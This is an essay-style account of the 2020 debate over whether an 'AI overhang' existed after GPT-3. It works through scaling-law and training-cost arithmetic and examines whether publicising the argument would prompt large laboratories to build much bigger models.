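# The "AI overhang" argument after GPT-3, and whether to speak openly about it

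## GPT-3, scaling laws and the meanings of "overhang"

An AI overhang is a state in which people could build far more capable AI with existing means but have not yet chosen to. The idea goes back at least to the 1990s. It became pressing in July 2020, when Andy Jones posted *Are we in an AI overhang?* on the discussion forum LessWrong. Jones (2020) worried that the world was already in one, based on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced two months before. He thought the large technology companies could pay for a model 100 to 1,000 times bigger as soon as they saw a reason to. If he was right, saying so publicly might give them that reason, but keeping quiet might leave everyone else unprepared for the result.

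### What GPT-3 was

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. Developers train the model on a large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as the 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 kept most of GPT-2's architecture and was trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia.

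The size of the model and the amount of text determine the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Each parameter requires two operations per token to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers often measure compute in petaflop/s-days instead. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, while GPT-2 had taken tens.

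In June 2020, Chuan Li published an outside estimate of GPT-3's training cost in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview for the cloud company Lambda. Li assumed Nvidia V100 chips running at 28 trillion operations a second and renting for $1.50 an hour. A single chip would then need 355 years, and the run would cost $4.6 million. The figure covers one successful run at the chip's theoretical speed and excludes salaries and failed experiments, but a large customer would be unlikely to pay list price. Most people who argued about GPT-3 that summer, including Jones, simply said $5 million.

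For that money OpenAI got a model that could take on many tasks without further training. A user typed in a description of the task and perhaps a few dozen worked examples, and the model continued the pattern. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues reported 86.4 per cent correct, against 68 per cent for the best earlier system. But GPT-3 did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. Li noted that it added two-digit numbers without error but got fewer than a tenth of five-digit sums right.

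### The scaling law

Before training the larger model, OpenAI had some grounds for expecting it to be better. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many models, ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token in text it had not seen. The loss is zero if a model always predicts the next token with certainty, and ln 10, or about 2.3, if it always divides its probability equally among ten tokens that include the correct one.

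The loss fell along a smooth curve as model size, data and compute grew together, and details such as the depth and width of the network made little difference. A scaling law is a fitted formula for such a curve. The independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he began in 2020, used the version fitted to the GPT-3 family of models:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, C is 3,640. Raised to the power −0.048, that gives 0.675, and multiplied by 2.57 it gives a loss of about 1.73. The table carries the calculation on to larger models. Its last column turns the loss back into the number of equally likely tokens between which the model is, in effect, choosing.

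| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Petaflop/s-days | Predicted loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3,640 | 1.73 | 5.7 |
| 10× | 36,400 | 1.55 | 4.7 |
| 100× | 364,000 | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 1,000× | 3,640,000 | 1.24 | 3.5 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a tenth of the remaining loss. Returns diminish steeply, and the formula is not guaranteed to hold outside the range in which people have tested it. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slopes differ from one experimental regime to another. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the reason the loss follows a power law as an open question. In 2022, researchers revised the recipe for dividing compute between model size and data. People were impressed in 2020 because the curve had held, with at most a slight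 bend, when Brown and colleagues extended it by two orders of magnitude in compute.

So a company could predict the loss of a model it had not built, but not what the model would be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, much as an economy's steady growth does not show which inventions are behind it. Branwen wrote that he did not know what abilities the step from 1.73 to 1.24 would bring, and that as far as he knew, nobody else did either. By the end of 2020 he had found almost no researcher willing to say in public what a model of a given size would or would not be able to do.

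He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, whereas a thousandfold increase in compute would cut it by only another 30 per cent. But the 3.3 is in bits (logarithms to base 2) and the 1.73 is in nats (natural logarithms). In nats, GPT-2's loss is about 2.30, so the fall to GPT-3 was 25 per cent. The next thousandfold increase would therefore bring a slightly larger proportional drop than the one that had just surprised people. If anything, this correction helps his case, though it still doesn't show which abilities a lower loss would bring.

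Small differences in loss can matter a good deal. Branwen's example is a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" when referring back to a woman named earlier in the sentence. Any reader would notice the errors, but always getting the pronoun right would lower the model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, because so few characters in a text depend on it.

### The scaling hypothesis and its reception

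Branwen used examples like this one to argue for the scaling hypothesis, the view that simple neural networks become generally intelligent if developers make them large enough and train them on enough data. A model that learns to predict text first picks up simple regularities, such as which letters are common, how words are spelled and which words go together. After that, its remaining errors concern things like who is alive in the story, whether ice cream melts or freezes in a freezer, and what follows from a premise. The model has to get these right to reduce its loss any further. Branwen argued that a model that predicted text as well as a person does would have to understand what a person understands.

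He also gave a good reason to doubt this. The argument describes what a very low loss would require, but leaves open whether training can reach that loss with existing text and computers. For years he had grouped the idea with other schemes that solve intelligence in principle but need an impossible machine. GPT-3 changed his mind because the curve had held and because the ability to pick up a task from a few examples had appeared without anyone designing it in. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, were more reserved. They thought scaling up pure text prediction would probably run into limits, and they proposed adding human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and images.

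Jones's worry does not depend on the whole hypothesis. It requires only that a model 100 or 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would be far more useful, even if nobody would call it generally intelligent.

According to Branwen, the paper attracted remarkably little interest. OpenAI published no blog post, and the researchers who commented were mostly dismissive. He thought that Google Brain and DeepMind, Google's two AI laboratories, had the chips, staff and budgets to go further but did not believe in scaling, and he noted that by late October 2020 nobody had announced a comparable model even a tenth of GPT-3's size. Branwen was a partisan, however, and his account fits the response of professionals better than that of the public. Li saw a lot of discussion on the technology forum Hacker News within days of the release, and his own overview drew more than 200 comments on Reddit. The lack of announcements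 also does not prove that the laboratories did not believe in scaling. One reader of Jones's post objected that Google might have trained such models privately, and that a company close to a breakthrough would have every reason to keep it secret.

### Three things called overhang

Writers on AI use "overhang" to mean unused hardware, unspent money, or the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. The three have different causes, and publicity would affect them differently.

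The hardware overhang is the oldest. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated how much computing power would match a brain. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (a thousand million instructions a second) to do the work of a human retina, and the brain is some 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS. The biggest supercomputers of the day managed a few million, and he expected their successors to reach 100 million within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because physicists needed these twenty-million-dollar machines for simulations that nothing else could run, and imitating one human being would not justify tying one up. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only once the hardware cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. His forecast implies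 a gap of more than ten years in which powerful enough computers exist but are used for other work.

The brain estimate is uncertain. Anders Sandberg, in a published comment on the paper, thought it might be ten to a hundred times too low. The economic half of the forecast has proved more accurate. Branwen noted that AlexNet, the 2012 neural network usually credited with starting the deep learning boom, came from a graduate student with two $500 graphics cards. But he overstated the case when he wrote that the world's computers could have produced GPT-3 "decades ago". A top supercomputer of 1998 ran at three million MIPS. Counting each instruction as one operation, it would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform the 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. If such machines doubled in speed every year, as computers were doing when Moravec wrote, the training time would have fallen to about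 three years by 2008. The overhang Branwen had in mind was real, but it went back roughly one decade.

An overhang of money exists when somebody could buy far more computing power for AI but has not decided to, even if all existing chips are in use or the extra ones have not yet been manufactured. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec a related question: if progress follows computing power, why not dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the few who stay? Moravec answered with a small model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would reach human-level AI in year 20, when workstations had become fast enough. If only ten researchers stayed and each had a machine costing $10 million a year, the hardware would be ready in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through the trial and error in time, since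 many discoveries depend on luck and so take many attempts. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without a formula for how discoveries depend on researchers and machines together.

The scaling laws of 2020 weakened Moravec's answer. They suggested that a buyer could get a better model from a known design, with few new discoveries, by paying for a larger training run. Jones meant this kind of overhang, and the rest of the dispute depends on it.

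Training a model takes far more compute than running it, and this gap would exist even if everyone had always spent as much as they could. Training GPT-3 took thousands of petaflop/s-days, yet the finished model could write 100 pages on about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, according to Brown and colleagues. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 for GPT-3. A cluster able to train the model in a month could therefore, on paper, produce some 350,000 tokens a second afterwards, enough for 35,000 copies writing ten tokens a second each. Real systems generate text less efficiently than they train on it, so the true number is lower, but Branwen also spoke of thousands of copies on the same hardware. Moravec had foreseen that a big computer at the factory would do the learning and each robot would get a copy of the result. Whoever trains a very capable model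 can put many copies of it to work the same day. Silence about budgets could delay the training of such a model, but it would not close the gap.

### The argument as an information hazard

Branwen prefaced his remarks on GPT-3's prospects with a passage by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about the atomic bomb. Wiener thought the one secret worth keeping had been that a bomb was possible, because scientists who know a problem has an answer are already halfway to finding it.

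In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The overhang argument poses such a risk because, if the money and the method already exist and only the decision is missing, an executive who is convinced by the argument has everything needed to begin. Its author cannot remove the risk by leaving out a technical secret, because the argument contains none and the dangerous part is its conclusion.

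## The July 2020 calculation and the limits it considered

Jones reached his conclusion with a few lines of arithmetic, using company budgets, the price of a chip and GPT-3's training compute. *Are we in an AI overhang?* is little more than a thousand words long, and he rounded most of its numbers to a single digit. That is reasonable for a question about factors of 100, but in a couple of places the rounding changes the answer.

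### What the companies could spend

Jones added perhaps $10 million for staff to the $5 million for GPT-3's compute, guessing the staff figure from the length of the author list and the size of OpenAI. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital such as buildings and data centres, for a total of $120 billion, which he called very roughly $100 billion. He thought a company of that size could plausibly put $1 billion or more into a model 100 times larger straight away. He compared this with Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, which was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market. He thought the only thing missing was a change of mind among executives, who still saw language models as blue-sky research rather than as a business whose time to profit could be measured in quarters.

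A company's budget shows how much it could spend, which is more than it has uncommitted. Much of the $20 billion in capital spending went to warehouses and to servers for paying customers, so a new project would have to displace other spending. How much it would displace depends on the price of compute.

### The price of compute

Jones used two prices for computing power. The higher one is based on Nvidia's V100, the data-centre chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, at $10,000 per chip and 30 trillion operations a second. Reaching one petaflop/s (10^15 operations a second) takes about 33 chips, which cost $333,000, or $913 a day if written off over a year. Jones rounded this to $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. Li's rental price works out at a similar figure, about $1,290.

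The lower price is based on a gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, at $1,000 and 125 trillion operations a second. The card reaches that speed only on its tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices. Eight cards provide one petaflop/s, and their purchase price spread over a year is $22 a day, which Jones rounded to $25. He attributed part of the gap between the two prices to Nvidia's hold over the cloud market, and part to the older estimate having left out tensor cores. The table applies both prices to GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days and to larger runs.

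| Training compute relative to GPT-3 | Petaflop/s-days | Cost at $1,000 each | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3,640 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100× | 364,000 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000× | 3,640,000 | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Jones recognized that if anyone could really have trained GPT-3 for $91,000, a university department would have done it. He suspected that other bottlenecks prevented such efficiency, and he offered the $25 figure only as a lower bound.

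Later measurements show that the $25 estimate was far too low. *Carbontracker* (2020), a paper on the energy used in training that came out the same month as Jones's post, also assumed that chips run at their tensor-core peak. It estimated that training GPT-3 would take about 28,000 V100-days, or 77 years on one chip. The actual figure was 405 years, according to *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). Dividing GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 operations by 405 years gives about 25 trillion operations a second, a fifth of the peak. Jones's assumption of 30 trillion was therefore close, and $1,000 was a good estimate for anyone buying V100s. A gaming card that also reached a fifth of its peak would cost about $110 per petaflop/s-day.

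The floor also leaves out electricity. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) reports that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, or about 350 kilowatt-hours per petaflop/s-day. At seven cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry paid, electricity alone would cost $25 per petaflop/s-day on a V100 cluster.

### Where the rounding matters

Jones put the cost of a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 at $1 billion and its compute at one zettaflop/s-day, or a million petaflop/s-days. But GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which he had in effect rounded down to 1,000. The larger model would take 3.64 million and cost $3.6 billion at the V100 price. Elsewhere in the post he imagined a network of 500,000 V100s, which would cost even more, $5 billion at $10,000 each. He had earlier given the same $1 billion figure for a model only 100 times larger than GPT-3, which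 is nearly three times too high.

Even at the higher price, the 100-fold model would cost $364 million, less than one per cent of what one of these companies spent in a year on research and capital together. The 1,000-fold model at that price would take 9 per cent of the same budget, or 18 per cent of research and development spending alone, and would equal nearly two of Waymo's funding rounds. An executive could probably get the smaller sum approved after one impressive demonstration, but the larger one would have to go before the board. A budget of $1 billion would cover the 1,000-fold model only if compute cost about $275 per petaflop/s-day, which is well below the V100 price but above the $110 for gaming cards. The claim of a 100-fold overhang therefore holds even on the most expensive reading of Jones's figures, while the 1,000-fold claim depends on cheaper chips or a buyer willing to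 spend more.

Jones's costs are for models "larger" in training compute, but many readers judged size by the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73. By that rule, 1,000 times the compute of GPT-3 would train a model with about 155 times the parameters, or 27 trillion. A model with 1,000 times the parameters would need nearly 13,000 times the compute. Training it would cost $47 billion at $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, more than any of the three companies had available to spend in a year.

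One reader objected that researchers have to train a model many times to try out different settings, so the real bill must be several times the quoted one. Another answered that OpenAI seemed to have trained the full GPT-3 only once, having used scaling laws to choose its settings from smaller models. The GPT-3 paper supports this reply. Brown and colleagues wrote that a bug had let some test questions into the training data, and that the cost of training made it infeasible to retrain the model. A few million dollars was a more serious expense for OpenAI than for Google.

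### Limits other than money

Jones then listed seven other things that might hold a buyer back: a breakdown of the scaling law, the length of text a model can process at once, the supply of data, networking, the supply of chips, commoditisation and the cost of running the finished model. He doubted that most of them would stop anyone for long.

GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1,500 words. It could fit that many words only because its tokens combine several letters, an encoding that Jones thought crippled it on many tasks. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3, each token is compared with the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Jones concluded that the existing design was unlikely to handle a text as long as a novel. He saw many plausible solutions, though they might not be ready within months.

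He may have been too pessimistic about the arithmetic. According to the operation count in Kaplan and colleagues, the comparisons increase the computation per token by a fraction equal to the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the width of the network. GPT-3's width is 12,288, so the comparisons add only 1.4 per cent at 2,048 tokens. They would add 95 per cent for a novel of 100,000 words, which is about 140,000 tokens. Memory was the harder problem, since a simple program stores a score for every pair of tokens.

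Networking worried Jones more, and he admitted he did not know enough to judge it. Connecting 500,000 V100s is a different kind of task from connecting 500, which is already hard. He thought engineers could probably design training methods suited to such a large network, but that testing them might take longer than a matter of months.

The scaling laws give some reason for concern here. Under the fits in Kaplan and colleagues, a 1,000-fold increase in compute requires a batch only about five times larger. A batch is the text a model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next. Developers can easily give different parts of a batch to different chips. But if the number of chips grows 1,000-fold and the batch only about fivefold, around 190 times as many chips have to work on each passage of text, constantly exchanging results. Engineers already had to do some of this for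 GPT-3. Li pointed out that its parameters filled 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the largest graphics card he considered held 48. A model with 27 trillion parameters would fill over 100,000 gigabytes. One of Jones's readers suggested, as a fallback, training 100 separate networks and combining their answers. That would make some use of the chips, though probably less than a single large network would.

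On chips, Jones divided $5 million by $10,000 and got 500 V100s running for a year, a little above the 405 that OpenAI actually needed. He estimated that this was about one per cent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. By the same figures, one 100-fold project would take a whole quarter's sales, and several companies attempting it together could exhaust the supply. A 1,000-fold project would take ten quarters' sales. Nvidia could raise production, but Jones thought it would struggle to do so in months. Of the limits he listed, this is the most awkward for his argument, because part of the 1,000-fold overhang consisted of chips that nobody had made yet.

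He did not include electricity in his list of limits. A training run 1,000 times the size of GPT-3's, using the same chips for a year, would draw about 147 megawatts continuously, as much as a small power station supplies. A run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would draw about 15 megawatts.

Jones used "commoditisation" to mean that if many companies trained similar models, competition would push the profit on each model towards zero. A drug company can recover its research costs because it holds a patent, but trained models had no such protection, and a company expecting thin profits has less reason to spend $1 billion. This might matter more later, but Jones did not expect it to matter soon, because so many systems were still run by people that replacing those systems would pay for many companies' research.

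For running costs, he started from OpenAI's figure of 0.4 kilowatt-hours per 100 pages. Assuming that hardware costs five times as much as electricity, he estimated 500 pages to the dollar. He multiplied the cost per page by 1,000 for the larger model and got $2, which would make casual experiments less attractive but was still cheap compared with a human writer. This estimate was too high. Running costs scale with the number of parameters, which would grow only about 155-fold by the rule of Kaplan and colleagues, so the price would be nearer 30 cents a page.

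### The dispute over 10,000 petaflop/s-days

The most serious technical problem was the scaling law itself, which Jones noted was expected to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days. That much compute cost $10 million at his higher price, far less than the companies could afford, and GPT-3 had already used 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A reader commented, citing the blogger nostalgebraist, that if GPT-3 was almost at the limit of its own scaling law, a company with $1 billion might gain little by spending it. The reader accepted that somebody could train a far larger model, but thought the supply of data would determine how good it was.

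The figure comes from a conflict between two of the laws in Kaplan and colleagues. One gives the lowest loss a developer can reach with a given amount of training compute C, in petaflop/s-days:

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The other gives the lowest loss that any model, however large, can reach with D tokens of text:

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

Connecting the compute law to the data law requires knowing how much text a developer uses at each level of compute. The 2020 recipe was to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and very little on more text, so the number of tokens grew only as C^0.26. For GPT-3's compute, this gives roughly 300 billion tokens, which is what OpenAI used. Putting C^0.26 into the data law gives a loss that falls as compute to the power −0.025 (the paper has −0.03). The loss in the compute law falls about twice as fast, with an exponent of −0.050,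 so at some point the compute law must predict a lower loss than the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues placed this point at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, and warned that the numbers could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

The warning was justified, because the two curves are nearly flat and almost parallel, so a slight shift in either moves their crossing a long way. With the constants printed beside the argument, where the amount of text grows as 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26, they cross at about 106,000 petaflop/s-days, or 29 times GPT-3's compute. With the constants in an appendix to the same paper, where it grows as 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27, they cross at about 11,000 petaflop/s-days, or three times GPT-3's compute.

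It was also unclear what would happen at the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues were sure only that their formulas had to fail at or before that point. They conjectured that a model there might have learned everything reliable that text could teach it, and that the remaining loss of about 1.7 was due to the unpredictability of language. GPT-3's predicted loss was 1.73. The two numbers come from different text collections and context lengths, so they aren't strictly comparable, but if the conjecture was right, almost no overhang would have been left and Jones's argument would have failed.

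Jones replied that he was surprised nobody else had brought this up, and that he might be misunderstanding something. He guessed that the limit came from the 1,024-token passages used in the experiments rather than from language in general, because there is only so much to learn from short extracts.

Branwen answered more confidently in a comment under the post. He called the crossing point very vague, anywhere between 10^4 and 10^6 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 had used on the order of 10^3 and was still on the curve. Its context window was also twice as long as in the earlier experiments, which had probably pushed the crossing point further away. He concluded that the crossing point might lie beyond the 100-fold to 1,000-fold increase under discussion.

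Branwen was right about the vagueness, but his conclusion does not follow from his own range. The paper's margin of error runs from 10^3 to 10^5 petaflop/s-days, and he raised it tenfold, to between 10^4 and 10^6. A 1,000-fold model would need 3.6 × 10^6 petaflop/s-days, which is above that range, while a 100-fold model would be well inside it. Rounding GPT-3 down to 10^3, as Jones did, makes this mistake easy. On any of these estimates, a company that spent $1 billion at the V100 price and followed the 2020 recipe stood a good chance of passing the crossing.

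*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, October 2020) gave a better answer. It found the same conflict in models trained on small images, and showed that the estimate was so sensitive that changing one exponent by 5 per cent moved the projections enormously. It hypothesised that larger models learn more from each example, until one pass over the data extracts nearly everything in it. Near the crossing, the loss would then switch from following the compute law to following the data law, and the best balance between model size and data might change.

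In *the scaling inconsistency*, nostalgebraist explained the idea by comparing data to a quarry and a model to a machine that extracts stone from it. A larger model is a better machine. Improving a wasteful machine yields more stone, but once the machine extracts nearly everything, getting more requires a bigger quarry. He thought GPT-3 was close to that stage. He concluded that developers would have to devote more of their compute to data, but he did not think this refuted the scaling hypothesis.

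That combines two limits Jones had listed separately, the breakdown of the scaling law and the supply of data, into one problem. Jones had assumed that data must grow with the square root of compute, so that a 1,000-fold model would need about 10 trillion tokens. The paper supports this, because the amount of text needed to prevent overfitting (learning the quirks of the training text) grows as C^0.54. The recipe, in which data grows as C^0.26, would supply only about 1.8 trillion. With 1.8 trillion tokens the data law permits a loss no lower than 1.38, which conflicts with the 1.25 that the compute law predicts. With 10 trillion tokens the data law permits 1.17, which removes the conflict. A company could therefore have kept scaling by collecting Jones's 10 trillion tokens and accepting a smaller model for the same compute, and researchers did shift the recipe in that direction in 2022.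 With the recipe unchanged, a 1,000-fold increase in compute beyond the crossing would have lowered the loss by about 16 per cent, compared with the 29 per cent that the compute law predicted.

Jones and nostalgebraist differed on whether anyone could find 10 trillion tokens. Jones reasoned that the world's 130 million books alone hold more than 10 trillion words and are a small part of everything people write, so he would have been surprised if data were the limit. He did not address the work of scanning the books and getting permission to use them. Nostalgebraist took the 410 billion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to be practically all the text there was, and expected training on text alone to stop being productive not far beyond GPT-3. But those 410 billion tokens were what remained after Brown and colleagues had filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to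 570 gigabytes. Much of the discarded text was presumably repetitive or worthless, but a developer with a better filter might have found more usable text in it. One of nostalgebraist's readers also argued for large specialised sources such as GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Nostalgebraist replied that hunting for such collections one by one would lose the breadth of a general crawl.

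The objection showed that Jones's calculation was incomplete, because money could buy chips at once, but a collection of good text ten or thirty times larger would take time to assemble. It did not show that a larger budget would be wasted.

### The forecast

Jones predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at "Google, Facebook and the like", with "timelines measured in months". He did not say whether the projects would begin or finish within that time, or whether he was measuring their size by compute or by parameters. His budget figures had not included Facebook. He later interpreted "months" as 18 months at most, and by the spring of 2021 he thought a 100-fold increase within that period was very unlikely.

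The forecast also fits poorly with his own list of limits, because he had conceded that longer texts, networking and chip production might each take more than months to sort out. The arithmetic supports the claim that a company could decide within months to build a 100-fold model, and pay for it, but it is much weaker evidence that the company could finish one.

Jones said that beyond 1,000 times GPT-3 he was theorising rather than pointing at big numbers. The case for going further depended on whether a model of that size would be obviously better than people at a wide range of economic work, which he considered plausible. If it was, investors would keep funding larger models until the biggest took up a substantial share of the world's output. In principle, models could grow by another factor of 1,000, at a cost of $1 trillion. (This figure carries over the earlier rounding, and at the V100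 price it is $3.6 trillion.) He did not think existing markets could raise that much, and expected commoditisation to stop them first. But governments might be able to, as might companies worth $100 trillion, if AI made such companies possible. The Apollo programme had taken a share of American output equivalent to about $1 trillion in 2020.

He also considered a more extreme case, in which the 1,000-fold model could design better algorithms and chips. Here he cited a scenario from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which the world economy doubles in four years. If the model did not obviously rival humans, he hoped that progress would fall back to the pace of chip improvement in the 2010s, leaving the world with something that was "merely HyperGoogle".

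## The dispute over whether publicity would prompt the spending

Jones thought someone could build a much larger model as soon as they decided to. For that to happen, evidence that scaling works has to reach someone with influence over money, that person has to believe it and obtain a budget, and engineers have to build the model. OpenAI had already published the evidence, and outsiders had no say over budgets or engineering, so anyone who hoped to stop a large project by keeping quiet could only try to keep executives from believing that scaling works. Most of the argument in 2020 was about how executives come to believe such things, and whether a forum post could make any difference.

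### Money without conviction

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argued that OpenAI's rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions", which they could not buy. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on why neural networks had taken so long to succeed. Sutskever said that the ideas had been around for years while the field lacked data and compute, and that once it had both, it still needed someone with the conviction that putting them together would work. Branwen thought Google was now in the same position. He wrote that copying GPT-3 would cost a trivial amount compared with what Google had spent on Waymo or its Go-playing program AlphaGo, although he warned against underestimating the tweaking involved.

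He gave different reasons for the two Google laboratories. He thought Google Brain was too practical to build a giant model unless it expected to use it soon in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by reproducing the brain module by module, which might take another decade or two. It would spend heavily on scaling up a module that worked, but it had no reason to stake the company on one simple network. It also had Google's money, plenty of talent and a lot of private code, so it was in no hurry. OpenAI had no such backing and could not have beaten DeepMind by using the same method, so it had little to lose by betting on scale.

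Branwen inferred all this as an outsider, from published projects, interviews and researchers' tweets. His main evidence was that researchers had criticised every OpenAI demonstration from GPT-1 onwards. He expected most of them to respond to GPT-3 by tweeting why it was a dead end, rather than admit that their own work was one and ask for tens of millions of dollars. He therefore thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race.

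One of Jones's readers offered T5 as a counterexample. In 2019 Google Brain had taken only half a year to build T5, a transformer eight times the size of GPT-2, and had concluded that model size was a key part of progress. The reader would not have been surprised if Google had released a trillion-parameter model by the end of 2020. T5 shows that at least one group at Google took scaling seriously and responded quickly to a competitor, but not that anyone senior enough to approve hundreds of millions of dollars agreed with them.

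### The secret of the atomic bomb

If a lack of belief was holding back the spending, news that could create belief was dangerous, which is why Branwen quoted Wiener's remark that knowing a bomb was possible took scientists halfway to building one. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener compared these scientists to codebreakers, for whom the most useful thing to know about a message is that it isn't gibberish. He thought talent and laboratories were so widely distributed that scientists with this knowledge could do the rest independently almost anywhere within a few years.

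Wiener was writing about a weapon that existed. Its closest counterpart in 2020 was GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper and then let outsiders try. Nobody had built a model 100 times larger, so Jones could not assure anyone that one would work. He could only extrapolate from a curve that, on some readings, was about to bend. By Wiener's reasoning, OpenAI gave away the secret when it published GPT-3, and the next equally important disclosure would be a successful larger model. Jones's post gave an executive a reason to think the answer existed, which was some help but much less than half the solution.

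Branwen's essay contains two more stories about the bomb that also bear on silence. The physicist Edward Teller recalled a conference at Princeton in March 1939 where the participants discussed how to make an atomic weapon and whether to work on it secretly. Niels Bohr told them that separating the rare form of uranium would mean turning the whole country into a factory. When Bohr later came to Los Alamos, he told Teller that the Americans had done just that. So here too, physicists understood that a bomb was possible, and roughly how much effort it would take, well before they had the conviction or the government money to build it.

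In the other story, a 1940 article in *Scientific American* told readers not to worry about an atomic bomb. The public had become concerned partly because certain scientists had stopped talking about the subject. People can therefore reveal a secret by going silent about it, at least when they are well known. Nobody would have noticed if Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, had kept his arithmetic to himself, but people would have noticed if a laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing on large language models.

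### The exchange under Jones's post

Branwen also made his case about conviction in a comment under *Are we in an AI overhang?*. One reader thanked him and planned to share the comment on Hacker News and Reddit. Another was not sure it should get much attention. This reader wrote that OpenAI was more altruistic than a typical AI research group, and that Branwen had in effect written a persuasive essay on why other groups should compete with it.

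The reader objected to Branwen's comment, not to Jones's cost calculation, and worried about who would build the larger models as well as how soon. Branwen had told OpenAI's rivals that they could afford to catch up and that only their own stubbornness was stopping them, which an ambitious executive might easily take as a dare.

The first reply was that executives needed no such prompting. Wondering why a competitor has a transformative capability that one's own company lacks "is not a hard thought to have". The writer would have been very surprised if managers at Google Brain and DeepMind were not already fighting over the long-term prospects of AI. The writer found OpenAI's decision to release an API, a service that lets outside programmers send text to GPT-3 and receive its output, more puzzling. The release had shown rivals what OpenAI could do and given them perhaps six to twelve months'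 warning of what it meant to deploy. The writer could only guess at the reasons. OpenAI might not have expected so much enthusiasm, or it might have wanted a demonstration for investors, who could supply the $10 billion it would need to keep up with Google.

This reply is persuasive about what convinces people. Anyone with access to the API could test GPT-3 on their own problems without having to trust Branwen or Jones. Branwen himself observed that the model attracted public attention only after people could try it.

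Another reply agreed that the idea was easy to think of but doubted that it would change what companies did, because it "takes a lot to turn the ship". It gave the example of traditional carmakers, which had been very slow to switch to electric cars even though an executive could have decided at any time in the previous 15 years that they were the future. Someone else agreed, saying that nobody had seriously doubted that petrol would eventually be replaced, but the change always seemed far enough off that a small research programme would do for now. There had been no fire alarm, meaning no event that made it embarrassing to keep waiting.

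The comparison works better for researchers than for companies. A carmaker that goes electric has to write off engine plants and compete with its own best-selling products, whereas Google could have added a larger language model to its existing products. One reader pointed out that GPT-3 could produce embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) for Google's search and advertising systems, where even a modest improvement ought to be worth billions. Google search already used a smaller language model, BERT. But a researcher who had spent ten years on hand-designed architectures stood to lose something if scale made those architectures unnecessary, and executives take advice from such researchers.

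### From belief to budget

Commenters on the post also discussed what an executive who half believed in scaling should do. One reader asked whether there was at least a 30 per cent chance that Google was right to hold back. The reader argued that applying massive computing power to the algorithms of 1997 would have improved performance but perhaps produced nothing worth selling, and that the same might be true in 2020. The person who replied accepted the 30 per cent figure but thought it would still be crazy not to spend $1 billion on the remaining 70 per cent chance of being first to market with a trillion-dollar technology.

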